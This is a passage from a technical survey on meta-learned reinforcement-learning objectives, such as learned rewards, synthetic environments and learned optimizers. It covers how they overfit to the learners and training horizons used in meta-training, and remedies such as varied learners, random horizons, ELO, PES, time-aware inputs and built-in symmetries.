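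Zheng and colleagues meta-trained their reward only on copies of one agent with different seeds, yet agents using other algorithms also learned from it. This is encouraging because it shows that a reward can transfer between algorithms without being trained on more than one. But the test took place in one small room, where a reward for visiting the right object leaves little scope for algorithms to respond differently. The results are reported as learning curves, which show that the new agents learned but don't give a single figure for the learner gap.

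### Synthetic environments that overfit to their learner

Differences between learners were larger when researchers learned the whole environment instead of just the reward. *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues, 2022) trained one neural network to stand in for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and another for Acrobot. Each network takes a state and an action and produces the next state and a reward. An agent trains only in this synthetic environment, and an evolution strategy then changes the network to improve the agent's score in the real one.

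Ferreira and colleagues compared two versions of meta-training. One kept the agent's hyperparameters fixed at tuned values, and the other randomly drew the learning rate, batch size, and network width and depth for each agent. Both used DDQN, a variant of DQN, as the agent algorithm and 16 versions of the environment per round, so the comparison varies the learners without changing how many there are.

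The researchers produced 40 synthetic environments each way and trained ten new agents with random hyperparameters in every one. The environments learned using agents with fixed hyperparameters clearly did worst, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Those learned using agents with varied hyperparameters trained new agents reliably, in 6,818 steps on average, compared with 16,887 for agents trained on the real CartPole.

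The comparison somewhat favors varied hyperparameters, because the test drew them from the same ranges as meta-training. On CartPole, the fixed learning rate was also slightly below the lowest value in the test, at 0.0003. Every test agent therefore took larger steps, up to ten times larger, than the agents used to meta-train the fixed-hyperparameter environments. This resembles the toy example, where an objective tuned for small steps failed with large ones. The results show that varying the learners helps within the range used in training, but Ferreira and colleagues note that they did not test values outside it.

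They did test other algorithms. Dueling DDQN is a close relative of DDQN with a different network structure, while TD3 is an actor-critic method, which they adapted to tasks with a fixed set of actions. The table gives the average number of training steps:

| Task and new learner | Real environment | Synthetic environment |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, Dueling DDQN | 12,745 | 6,781 |
| CartPole, TD3 | 17,874 | 6,287 (five selected environments) |
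| Acrobot, Dueling DDQN | 29,531 | 18,376 |
| Acrobot, TD3 | 80,837 | 14,408 (five selected environments) |

Transfer to Dueling DDQN worked well on both tasks. Transfer to TD3 was limited, though this is not apparent from the low step counts in the table. On CartPole, Ferreira and colleagues tested how well each synthetic environment trained TD3, then kept the five that looked good. TD3 was therefore no longer a held-out learner, and its results include the selection effect described earlier.

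The step counts also come from different stopping rules. Training in the real environment stops when the agent solves the task. Training in a synthetic one stops when the agent's reward there levels off, even if it has learned nothing useful, so a shorter run is not necessarily an advantage. On Acrobot, for example, many TD3 runs failed, with an average return of −343, where −100 counts as solved and −500 is the minimum.

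### Reward networks

Ferreira and colleagues also kept the real environment and learned only a reward. Their reward network computes a number Φ(*s*) for each state, and they tried several ways of using it. Two of these add it to the original reward *r*:

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r + \Phi(s')$$

Here *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. The left-hand form leaves the best policy unchanged whatever Φ is, but the right-hand form may change it. Two other versions leave out the original reward *r*.

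These reward networks depended less on their learners than the synthetic environments did. Varying the agents' hyperparameters during meta-training brought no improvement, so the researchers kept them fixed, and the rewards still worked with varied hyperparameters at test time. One likely reason is that the agent still experiences the real environment, so there is less that the network can get wrong.

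The rewards also transferred from Q-learning to the related algorithm SARSA, from DDQN to Dueling DDQN, and from TD3 to PPO. In these tests, the two versions above sped up learning or improved the final result, by amounts that varied with the task. But on two of the four tasks, some versions first trained good policies and then made them worse. Ferreira and colleagues do not know why and recommend stopping training early.

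The learned reward suggests a possible cause for one of those tasks, Cliff Walking. The agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, losing one point per move and 100 if it falls. The reward learned in the left-hand form above keeps agents in the row next to the cliff, which shortens the search for the goal. This suits Q-learning, which estimates an action's value as if the agent will never move randomly afterwards, whereas SARSA takes random moves into account.

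During meta-training, the Q-learning agent acted at random 1% of the time, while the new agents did so 10% of the time. If a random move is equally likely in all four directions, this difference raises the chance of falling while passing the ten cliff squares from about 2.5% to 22%. A reward that helps an agent that rarely explores can therefore be dangerous for one that explores more. This calculation does not prove that the cliff caused the decline, especially since it does not explain the similar decline on CartPole.

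Agents trained with the learned reward for Cheetah quickly reached a return of about 3,000 and then stopped improving. The outer loop had scored rewards by how quickly agents reached 3,000, so a reward that took them further would not have scored any higher for it. Varying the learners would not have corrected this, because the limit came from the designer's measure.

### Sampling the algorithm as well

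Transfer to TD3 had been poor, so an obvious next step was to include several algorithms in meta-training. *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liesen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did this for synthetic environments, giving each inner learner a random algorithm with random hyperparameters. The algorithms were PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC (another actor-critic method) for tasks with continuous actions, and PPO, SAC, DQN and DDQN for tasks with a fixed set of actions.

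Liesen and colleagues also simplified the synthetic environments to contextual bandits, in which each episode lasts one step. The environment presents a state, and the agent acts and receives a reward. Such a bandit can still teach an agent to act well over many steps if the reward for each action equals the total return that the action would lead to under the best policy. They prove that a bandit with this property exists for any standard environment.

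In one comparison, they replaced the random hyperparameters in meta-training with fixed ones. These environments did worse when the test varied the hyperparameters, but agents trained in them were still less sensitive to their hyperparameters than agents trained in the real environment. This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' result.

To test learners outside the meta-training distribution, Liesen and colleagues made three changes:

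- They replaced the agents' two hidden layers of 64 units with one layer of 512.
- They replaced the activation function tanh with another, called swish.
- They trained a policy with an evolution strategy instead of gradients.

Neither change to the network hurt performance, and the evolution strategy worked well across the synthetic environments. The results are plots of 20 runs for each learner, without a table of scores. Still, the evolution strategy is the strongest test here of transfer to a new learner, because it differs from every algorithm in meta-training. Transfer to the new networks is also notable because all the inner learners had shared one architecture, which the software required to run many of them in parallel.

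They also used a synthetic version of Pendulum, a simple control task, to meta-train a replacement for part of PPO's loss. The new loss beat PPO's on Pendulum and was comparable on Hopper. So the synthetic environment remained useful even when the learner's loss was changing during meta-training.

Another of their tests uses no learner. They calculated the action with the highest reward in every state and checked how well that policy did in the real environment. It did well, so any algorithm that can find the highest-reward action should end up with a good policy. The same check would be useful for other learned objectives where the optimum is easy to compute. If the optimum is bad, learners can do well only by failing to reach it, and a more capable learner may do worse.

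### When a correct objective still suits only some learners

A good optimum helps only if the learner can find it. Liesen and colleagues tried building the bandit for Pendulum from their proof, using a trained expert's estimates of return as the rewards. In theory this should have produced near-expert policies, but it worked poorly. They suggest this was because similar actions had almost the same reward, and the differences were small compared with the overall size of the rewards.

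Reward models for language models can have the same problem. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and usually comes from data on which answers people prefer. Suppose two reward models score a poor, a decent and an excellent answer as follows:

| Reward model | Poor | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both rank the answers correctly. Now take a language model that chooses between two answers and gives the better one with probability *p*. If *z* is the parameter that controls this choice (the log-odds of the better answer), the gradient of the expected reward is

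$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

A weak model that gives poor and decent answers equally often receives a gradient of 0.225 from reward model A and 0.025 from reward model B. A strong model that gives decent and excellent answers equally often receives 0.025 from A and 0.225 from B. At first, A therefore trains the weak model nine times faster than the strong one, and B does the opposite, even though A and B rank every pair of answers the same way.

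*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that if the answers a language model tends to give all receive similar rewards, training is slow however accurate the reward model is. A reward model that works well for one language model can therefore work badly for another. The paper's experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory.

Rescaling the rewards would remove the difference in the two-answer example, but it would also magnify any errors in the scores. Accuracy tests alone can't detect the problem, so developers should also test a reward model by training the language model that will use it. How well these reward models work depends on the learner, but this isn't meta-overfitting, because no outer loop selected them based on a learner's performance. This suggests that an objective can fail with a new learner even if its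 meta-training was sound.

### Diversity or simply more learners

A larger population usually contains more varied learners, so a gain from population size can be mistaken for a gain from diversity. The best evidence that diversity itself matters is Ferreira and colleagues' comparison of fixed and varied hyperparameters, because both versions used 16 candidates per round. Liesen and colleagues' version of the comparison also suggests that diversity matters. Both studies examined synthetic environments and tested hyperparameters from the ranges used in meta-training.

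This evidence is missing for architectures and algorithms. Liesen and colleagues' environments transferred better than Ferreira and colleagues', but the newer method also used up to 256 candidates per round instead of 16 and ran for 2,000 rounds instead of 200, for up to 160 times as many training runs. It also used one-step episodes and learned which states to show the agent. Any of these changes could have contributed, and the comparison with fixed hyperparameters did not include a version with just one algorithm. MetaGenRL's experiments varied the number of agents but never their architecture or settings.

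A direct test would meta-train the same type of objective on four populations:

| | Identical learners | Varied learners |
|---|---|---|
| 20 learners | Baseline | Effect of diversity |
| 80 learners | Effect of numbers | Effect of both |

All four would need several meta-training seeds each and the same total number of training steps, so the larger populations would have shorter meta-training. The identical learners should have typical settings so that they don't start at a disadvantage. The final test should use an algorithm from a different family, since Ferreira and colleagues' results with Dueling DDQN alone would not have revealed the trouble with TD3. If 20 varied learners produced a better objective for that algorithm than 80 identical ones, diversity would be the more likely explanation.

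## Choosing how long learners train before the objective is judged

An objective meta-trained with many kinds of learner can still depend on how long those learners train. Their training runs are usually far shorter than the ones people later want to use the objective for, so the outer loop tends to select objectives that help quickly over ones that help more but later.

### Why meta-training uses short horizons

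Computing an outer gradient with the chain rule requires storing the learner's state after every update, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of updates (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021, *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*).

The gradient also becomes unreliable. A change in η affects the final learner through every later update, and each update multiplies the effect by some factor. In one dimension, with step size α and curvature *h*, the factor is 1 − α*h*. Over 200 updates, a factor of size 1.05 magnifies the effect about 17,000 times, while a factor of size 0.95 shrinks it to less than a twenty-thousandth. This may be why MetaGenRL did worse when Kirsch and colleagues used five inner steps instead of one.

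Finally, long runs take a lot of compute. Celo2's meta-training used 100,000 outer steps. At 50 inner updates per outer step, that is 5 million inner updates, but it would be 2 billion if each outer step required a complete run of 20,000 updates.

Designers save computation either by ending lifetimes early or by letting them continue but computing each outer gradient over only a few updates. DiscoRL takes the second approach, with long agent lifetimes. This approach includes late stages of training, but its gradients don't capture how the objective's early effects on the learner influence those later stages.

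### How the weighting of horizons picks the winner

Suppose objective A yields 0.5 points per update on the designer's measure. Objective B yields 0.2 points per update for the first ten updates, while the agent explores, and 1.0 per update after that. After *H* updates, where *H* > 10, the total is 0.5*H* for A and 2 + (*H* − 10) for B. The totals are equal at 16 updates, and B's is higher from then on.

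An outer loop with a horizon of ten would always choose A. Using several horizons seems to solve the problem, but the result depends on how the outer loop combines them:

| Horizon | A, total | B, total | A, per update | B, per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 20 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 9.375 | 11.75 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

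If the four horizons are equally likely, B has the higher average total return and A has the higher average return per update. Long runs count for more in the total because they contain more updates, whereas dividing by length gives every run the same weight. The weighting of the horizons therefore matters as much as their variety.

Published methods differ in how the outer objective uses the losses from a training run. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* sums them, *Celo2* averages them, and VeLO used only the final loss. If only the last update counted, B would win by 0.6 to 0.5.

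### Short-horizon bias

The example assumes that quick gains and later gains conflict. Wu and colleagues showed why they often do when a model trains on noisy data. They studied a loss that is a simple quadratic bowl, except that its lowest point moves at random with every update:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\theta_i - c_i)^2, \qquad c_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

Here *h_i* is the curvature in direction *i*, and *c_i* is the temporary low point. The random movement stands for the noise from training on small batches of data. With learning rate α, the expected squared distance from the true minimum changes at each update as follows:

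$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2] \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha h_i)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2] + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The first term is progress and the second is noise. A high learning rate speeds up progress in flat directions, where *h_i* is small, but makes the parameters fluctuate more from noise in steep ones.

Take one steep direction (*h* = 1) and one flat direction (*h* = 0.01), with σ² = 1/*h* as in the paper's own experiment. Suppose the steep direction contributes 0.5 to the loss at the start and the flat one 2, leaving out the noise that no learning rate can remove. The recursion then gives:

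| Learning rate | Loss after 10 updates | Loss after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.04 | 1.66 |
| 1 throughout | 2.14 | 0.77 |
| 1 for 90 updates, then 0.1 | 2.14 | 0.41 |

After ten updates, the low learning rate is ahead because it has quickly reduced the noise in the steep direction. But it has made almost no progress in the flat direction, where most of the loss lies. Over 100 updates, the best schedule keeps the rate high and lowers it at the end. An outer loop with a ten-update horizon would reject that schedule.

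Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions and 250 updates. The expected final loss was 4.25 with a schedule optimized for the final loss and 42.19 with the best fixed learning rate and momentum. It was 63.86 with a greedy schedule that always chose the best learning rate and momentum for the next update. The greedy schedule's loss was therefore 15 times that of the optimized schedule, and higher than with fixed values.

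The bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. If all directions have the same curvature and noise, the greedy choice is also optimal, at least for gradient descent without momentum.

The same bias appeared in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 updates, then ran each schedule for 20,000 updates. The schedule fitted on the shortest horizon ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted on the longest. Classification error differed less drastically.

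A better outer optimizer would not help, and Wu and colleagues warn that it could make the final results worse. In some early runs, poor outer optimization left the learning rate stuck at values that happened to work well. A stronger search fits the short-horizon score more closely, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

### Random horizons and curricula

The simplest remedy is to draw the length of each run at random. Many learned optimizers use a log-uniform distribution:

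$$p(N) = \frac{1}{N \ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}$$

Sampling the length of each run log-uniformly makes a run between 100 and 200 updates as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000. This adds no computation and prevents the objective from relying on one exact length, but it favors short runs. With the range of 100 to 2,000 updates used in *Celo2*, the median run has 447 updates. Because every run starts from the beginning, meta-training spends about as many updates on the first 100 steps of a run as on all steps after 1,000. A uniform distribution over the same range raises the share of updates after step 1,000 from 16% to 25%.

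A curriculum starts with short runs and lengthens them as the objective improves. After *j* runs, the horizon is

$$N_j = \min\left(N_{\max},\; N_{\text{init}} + \left\lfloor \frac{j}{N_{\text{period}}} \right\rfloor \Delta_N\right)$$

so it grows by Δ_N after every *N*_period runs until it reaches the maximum. This avoids long runs with an untrained objective, which are likely to diverge. VeLO's meta-training gradually increased both the size of the problems and the length of the runs, and according to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), this improved generalization.

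A curriculum can also let learners train for too long. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* compared maximum lengths of 10,000 and 30,000 updates for one learned optimizer. Training with the shorter maximum was more stable and gave better results on new tasks.

Curricula can also apply to lengths other than training length. Liesen and colleagues used one for the length of the episodes on which they evaluated their agents.

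### Starting some runs in the middle

Another way to cover late training is to stagger lifetimes, mixing learners of different ages instead of starting them all from the beginning. This is also an option for MetaGenRL. Gaspard drew lifetimes of 100,000 to 1 million steps, weighted so that each length took up roughly a quarter of the total training steps, but did not test how this choice affected the result.

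ELO, the method in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, stores a learner's state from the point in its run where the loss was lowest, because training stalled or diverged after that point. The next run resumes from the stored state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh, so a chain averages five runs. In a test with a probability of 0.9, some learners reached step 91,221, although no single run exceeded 2,000 updates.

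On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the learned optimizer faced late training before it could make reliable updates. ELO therefore starts by copying an expert, a hand-designed optimizer such as AdamW. The learner's parameters follow a mixture of the two optimizers' updates, and the outer loss is a mixture too:

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-w)\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{expert}} + w\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{learned}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

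The weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, so the learned optimizer can eventually do better than the expert.

The paper meta-trained its optimizers on small images, then used them to train two standard image classifiers for 50,000 updates. The first three rows use small_fc, the learned optimizer from *Practical tradeoffs*:

| Optimizer | Meta-training time | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
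|---|---|---|---|
| small_fc, log-uniform horizons | 3 h 14 min | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc, curriculum up to 10,000 | 3 h 23 min | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| small_fc, ELO | 4 h 23 min | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, log-uniform horizons | 5 h 11 min | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, ELO | 6 h 25 min | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW | – | 75.8% | 74.0% |

The curriculum more than doubled small_fc's accuracy on the second classifier with 5% more meta-training time, and ELO raised it further with 36% more. But both versions also imitated an expert, so the gains can't be attributed to longer horizons alone. In a separate test on a small language model, imitation without resumed runs substantially improved results. Adding resumed runs improved them further, and the advantage grew later in training, as expected if the resumed runs corrected a short-horizon bias.

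The best resume probability also depended on the final task. On an image task with 10,000 updates, 0.1 gave the lowest loss. On a language model with about 19,000 updates, 0.8 did better than 0.1 or 0.5. The tasks differ in more than length, so this only suggests that longer training favors a higher probability. The researchers chose 0.8 using that language model and also reported results on it, so the model was not strictly held out.

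### Bootstrapped targets

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to look further ahead without computing gradients through more updates. The learner first makes *K* updates. A copy then continues for several more with the current learned rule, and its policy becomes a fixed target. The outer loop changes η so that the learner would have come closer to the target after only *K* updates:

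$$\min_\eta \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{target}} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_K(\eta)}\big)$$

The extra updates require computation, but the computer doesn't have to store them for the gradient. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the effect as reducing short-sightedness by encouraging the learner to reach the target in fewer steps. Flennerhag and colleagues reported a new best result on Atari for agents that do not learn a model of their environment.

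Bootstrapping also helped outside reinforcement learning. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) meta-learns starting parameters for networks that represent signals such as images. Bootstrapping consistently improved results, even when training and testing used the same number of updates, and learners trained without it adapted less well at test time. The learner could have made its distance to the target small by settling where the extra updates could not improve it, but the paper checked for this and found that the target stayed better than the learner.

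However, the current rule largely determines the target. If that rule behaves like objective A, the target shows where A leads after more updates, not where B would have led. Bootstrapping should therefore be more reliable at speeding up progress along the rule's current path than at revealing a different one.

### Evolution strategies over whole lifetimes

An evolution strategy scores random changes to η, so it needs no gradients through the inner updates. The score can come from the end of a complete lifetime, so improvements that appear late in training count fully. But each outer step then requires running many complete lifetimes. VeLO used this approach, which partly explains why it took an enormous amount of compute.

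Persistent evolution strategies, or PES, from Vicol and colleagues, make it possible to update η several times within a lifetime. The table compares the options for a lifetime of *T* updates, windows of *K* updates and *N* random changes:

| Method | Inner updates per outer step | Memory grows with | Counts effects beyond the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, whole lifetime | *T* | *T* | Yes |
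| Chain rule, one window | *K* | *K* | No |
| Evolution strategy, whole lifetime | *N* × *T* | *N* | Yes |
| Evolution strategy, one window | *N* × *K* | *N* | No |
| PES | *N* × *K* | *N* | Yes |

Two windows are enough to see how it works. Call the random changes in the two windows ε₁ and ε₂. The loss in the second window, *L*₂, depends on both, because ε₁ has already changed the learner's parameters by the time that window begins. An ordinary evolution strategy applied to the second window alone multiplies *L*₂ by ε₂, so it measures only the immediate effect. PES multiplies it by the sum of the changes so far:

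$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)\,L_2\big] \;\approx\; \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \eta_1} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \eta_2}$$

Here η₁ and η₂ are the objective's parameters in the first and second windows, and σ is the standard deviation of the random changes. In the earlier example with windows of ten updates, B loses 3 points relative to A in the first window and gains 5 in every later one. A method that evaluates each window separately attributes only the loss to the exploration, whereas PES also attributes the later gains to it.

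Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for a slightly smoothed version of the loss, but it can be noisy. After *k* windows, the sum of the changes has a standard deviation of √*k* σ, so in the last of 40 windows it is about six times as large as in the first. The learner's current state also reflects older versions of η, since η changes during the lifetime. Small outer steps reduce this problem but slow meta-training.

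PES uses so little compute that Celo2 needs only 4.5 GPU hours of meta-training, but it removes truncation bias only within the lifetimes it runs. If those lifetimes end after 2,000 updates, PES provides no information about performance at update 50,000.

### Telling the objective how much time is left

The remedies so far are still meant to find one objective that suits every horizon. An objective that takes the horizon as an input could act like A in runs shorter than 16 updates and like B in longer ones. Over the four horizons in the example, its average total would be 12.875 and its average return per update would be 0.6. It would beat both A and B under either weighting, so the choice of weighting would matter less.

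Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried this with two learned rules. They gave LPG, the update rule first trained on toy worlds, two extra inputs:

$$\frac{n}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \log N$$

where *n* is the number of steps the agent has taken and *N* is the number it will take in total. The other rule, LPO, is a learned replacement for part of PPO's loss. It received only *n*/*N*, because they meta-trained it at a single horizon.

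They used an evolution strategy over complete lifetimes. For LPG, which trained on many tasks, they tested each random change and its opposite on the same task and counted only which one performed better. This prevented tasks with large rewards from dominating and made meta-training more stable.

On grid worlds kept out of meta-training, the new version of LPG achieved a higher final return than the original at every horizon tested. On a task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps. Agents with longer horizons kept their actions random for longer and so explored more. They usually had lower returns than agents with shorter horizons at the same step, but higher final returns. The averages cover five meta-training runs and 128 test seeds. Adding an ordinary learning-rate schedule to the original LPG made no significant difference.

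The new version of LPO was trained only on a simplified Space Invaders but significantly outperformed both the original and PPO on a wide range of other games and simulated robots. The robot runs lasted 50 million steps, compared with 10 million in meta-training. The learned rule increased the probability of most sampled actions at the start of training and became cautious near the end. It often overtook PPO only late in training, so a short-horizon test would not have shown its advantage. These results come from three seeds.

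The extra inputs did not help without an outer objective that covered many updates. Jackson and colleagues also meta-trained the new LPG with gradients through only a few updates at a time. Its returns were lower at every horizon, and its behaviour did not consistently adapt to the total training length. A rule can't learn to use the remaining time if its outer objective doesn't reward doing so.

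The user also has to know the length of the run in advance. In the example, an objective set for 40 updates would collect 2 points instead of 5 if the run stopped after ten. VeLO has the same requirement. To test ways of continuing a finished run, its developers split runs of 20,000 steps in two at a random point and tried several ways of joining the halves. *VeLO* reports that increasing the stated number of steps worked best in 49% of the experiments and resetting the step counter in 25%, so neither was dependable.

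### What learned optimizers achieve on longer runs

VeLO is the clearest example of a learned optimizer that works only up to a certain run length. It was meta-trained on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then fine-tuned on runs of up to 200,000. On the long runs tested, it was far more effective than a tuned hand-designed optimizer up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 or more, its performance worsened, both in absolute terms and relative to the hand-designed optimizer. Even with a huge meta-training budget, VeLO did not learn a rule that kept working much beyond the run lengths it was trained on.

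*Celo2* reports that, on an ImageNet run 25 times as long as any in meta-training, its optimizer reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps and beat a tuned AdamW. On Atari games, PPO agents trained with Celo2 learned about as well as those trained with AdamW, while agents trained with VeLO stopped improving at much lower returns.

Part of the reason is that Celo2 doesn't learn the step size, which is where Wu and colleagues found the bias. It learns only the direction of each update and rescales the result to a standard size. The user then chooses a learning rate and a hand-designed schedule that adapts to the run's length by lowering the rate towards the end. Rescaling also lowered the final loss on a small language model from 3.961 to 3.812, but only when the researchers used it during meta-training as well.

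Celo2 also uses a step from Muon to spread its updates more evenly across directions. Wu and colleagues suggested that short horizons might be harmless if a method could even out the curvature, so this step may also reduce short-horizon bias. The Celo2 paper shows that the step improves results but does not test whether it does so by reducing the bias.

Giving a learned optimizer information about time can cause overfitting. The inputs to the older small_fc optimizer include functions of the absolute step number *n*, such as tanh(*n*/10,000 − 1). During meta-training on runs of up to 2,000 updates, this input stays between −0.76 and −0.66, but by step 50,000 it is close to 1. Such values never occur in meta-training, which may contribute to the optimizer's poor results on long runs. An input such as *n*/*N*, the fraction of the run completed, stays between 0 and 1 for runs of any length.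 Celo2 has no inputs about training progress.

Adding ELO improved Celo2 again, as the accuracy table showed. Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, and Muon did better only at 1.3 billion. But the language-model runs lasted about 18,000 to 19,000 updates, and the image runs lasted 50,000. Among the recent optimizers discussed here, the longest run was 100,000 steps, in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization*. The newer optimizers therefore work much further beyond the length of their own meta-training than VeLO did, and with a tiny fraction of the compute, but they were not tested up to the 200,000 steps at which VeLO began to fail.

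### From optimizers to rewards

Some of this progress may not carry over to learned rewards. A user can correct an optimizer's step size by hand because it is a single number, separate from the direction of the update, but a reward has no such setting. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, whether the reward should favor worms or fish depends on how long the agent lives, and changing the learning-rate schedule cannot turn one reward into the other.

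Early results are also less informative in reinforcement learning. An image classifier's loss usually starts falling quickly, so even a short run provides some information, but an agent's return can stay flat for a long time and then jump. In Gaspard's tests, agents trained with Disco103 averaged 327 points on the Atari game Qbert after 500,000 steps and 874 after 4 million. GREMLIN's late success on Acrobot followed the same pattern. A method like ELO, which stores the state with the lowest loss, would have little basis for choosing a state while they all score the same.

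Rewards also affect what data the learner sees. A reward that sends an agent to the wrong part of its world changes the data for all later updates, whereas an optimizer that makes a few bad updates still receives its next batch from the same dataset. Early mistakes may therefore do more lasting damage with a learned reward than with a learned optimizer. Imitating an expert would also be harder, because the obvious expert for a learned reward is the task's own reward, which provides little to imitate where it is sparse.

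The best direct evidence for reinforcement learning is therefore the work on temporally aware rules, which relied on environments that needed little enough compute to simulate thousands of complete lifetimes. With DiscoRL's longest lifetimes of 200 million steps, testing 100 random changes would take 20 billion steps for a single outer update, more than half the steps in Disco57's entire meta-training.

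## Restricting what the learned objective can see and express

Varied tasks, learners and horizons make overfitting costly during meta-training. Restricting the objective's inputs or form makes some kinds of overfitting impossible, whatever meta-training happens to sample. If an objective *f* receives only the features *x* of a situation, then for any two situations *u* and *v*

$$x(u) = x(v) \;\Rightarrow\; f_\eta(x(u)) = f_\eta(x(v)) \quad \text{for every } \eta$$

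A learned reward that doesn't take the direction of a move as input can't include a bonus for moving left, even if the food was on the left in every training task.

However, other inputs may carry the same information. If the food is always five moves away in training, a reward function that receives the time step can still learn to give reward at step five. The designer therefore has to consider what information the inputs carry indirectly, as well as what they are.

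### Fewer inputs and fewer parameters

The safest inputs mean the same thing in every task. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) gives LPO, its learned replacement for part of PPO's loss, only two quantities as input. One is *r*, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. The other is the advantage *A*, rescaled within each batch, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Lu and colleagues considered adding other inputs, such as training progress or information about the task, but many of these differ in scale or size between environments.

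LPO was meta-trained only on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but it beat PPO without retuning in most of the simulated-robot environments tested. Those environments also used different numbers of training steps and updates, so the horizon and some of the learner's settings changed along with the task.

LPO's network has 1,152 weights (eight inputs computed from *r* and *A*, 128 hidden units and one output). That is far fewer than MetaGenRL's 15,000 or LPG's 200,000, but still many for an objective trained in one environment, so the number of weights is unlikely to explain the transfer. The inputs probably matter more, because even a huge network could compute the penalty only from *r* and *A*, which contain little that is specific to Ant.

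Removing inputs can also remove information the objective needs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* tested OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning that takes 20 inputs, including training progress and a measure of how inactive each neuron is. A version called No Features, which receives only the parameter, its gradient and averages of past gradients, failed to learn when meta-trained on Ant.

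### Built-in symmetries

A symmetry forces a learning rule to treat interchangeable things alike. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Suppose the first machine pays far more in every training task. A recurrent network such as RL², which contains both the policy and the learning rule, will learn to choose the first machine immediately and ignore the payouts. If the second machine pays more in a new task, the network still chooses the first. A symmetric rule can't tell the machines apart in advance, so it has to learn from the payouts which one to choose.

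Learned losses get much of this symmetry from backpropagation, which applies the same rule to every weight, works for networks of any size, and does not depend on the order of inputs and outputs. The loss itself must not break the symmetry, though. If ρ reorders the network's outputs *y* so that *y′_b* = *y*_ρ(*b*), the gradients have to change places in the same way:

$$\frac{\partial f_\eta(y')}{\partial y'_b} = \left[\frac{\partial f_\eta(y)}{\partial y}\right]_{\rho(b)}$$

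MetaGenRL meets this condition because it treats all parts of an action alike, and LPG meets it because it uses only the probability of the chosen action.

Kirsch and colleagues built SymLA to test whether symmetries help without backpropagation. It replaces every weight of a network with a small recurrent network, and all the small networks share the same parameters. They meta-trained SymLA and an ordinary recurrent network on simple control tasks, then shuffled the order of the observations and actions. SymLA did as well as before, while the ordinary network failed. In a grid world with hearts worth 1 and traps worth −1, the researchers swapped the two values after meta-training. The ordinary network kept collecting hearts, but SymLA learned to collect traps.

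These results follow almost directly from SymLA's design, because swapping the values is equivalent to swapping two inputs that it treats identically. Moving SymLA from a grid world to CartPole is a more informative test, since no symmetry connects the two. SymLA still learned in CartPole, but the ordinary network did not.

SymLA can still overfit to anything its symmetries do not cover. After meta-training with two slot machines, its regret over 100 choices was 4.2 when tested with two machines, but between 120 and 140 with eight to twelve. The larger figures are doubtful, because regret can't exceed 100 when each choice is worth at most one point, but they suggest that SymLA did much worse with more machines. After meta-training with eight machines, its regret was between 12 and 17 for every number tested.

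Symmetry also has drawbacks. In the original grid world, the ordinary network collected hearts from the start, whereas SymLA had to discover in every lifetime which object was good. SymLA is also 256 times slower if it has as many small networks as the ordinary network has parameters, although it may need fewer small networks than that.

### Short symbolic programs

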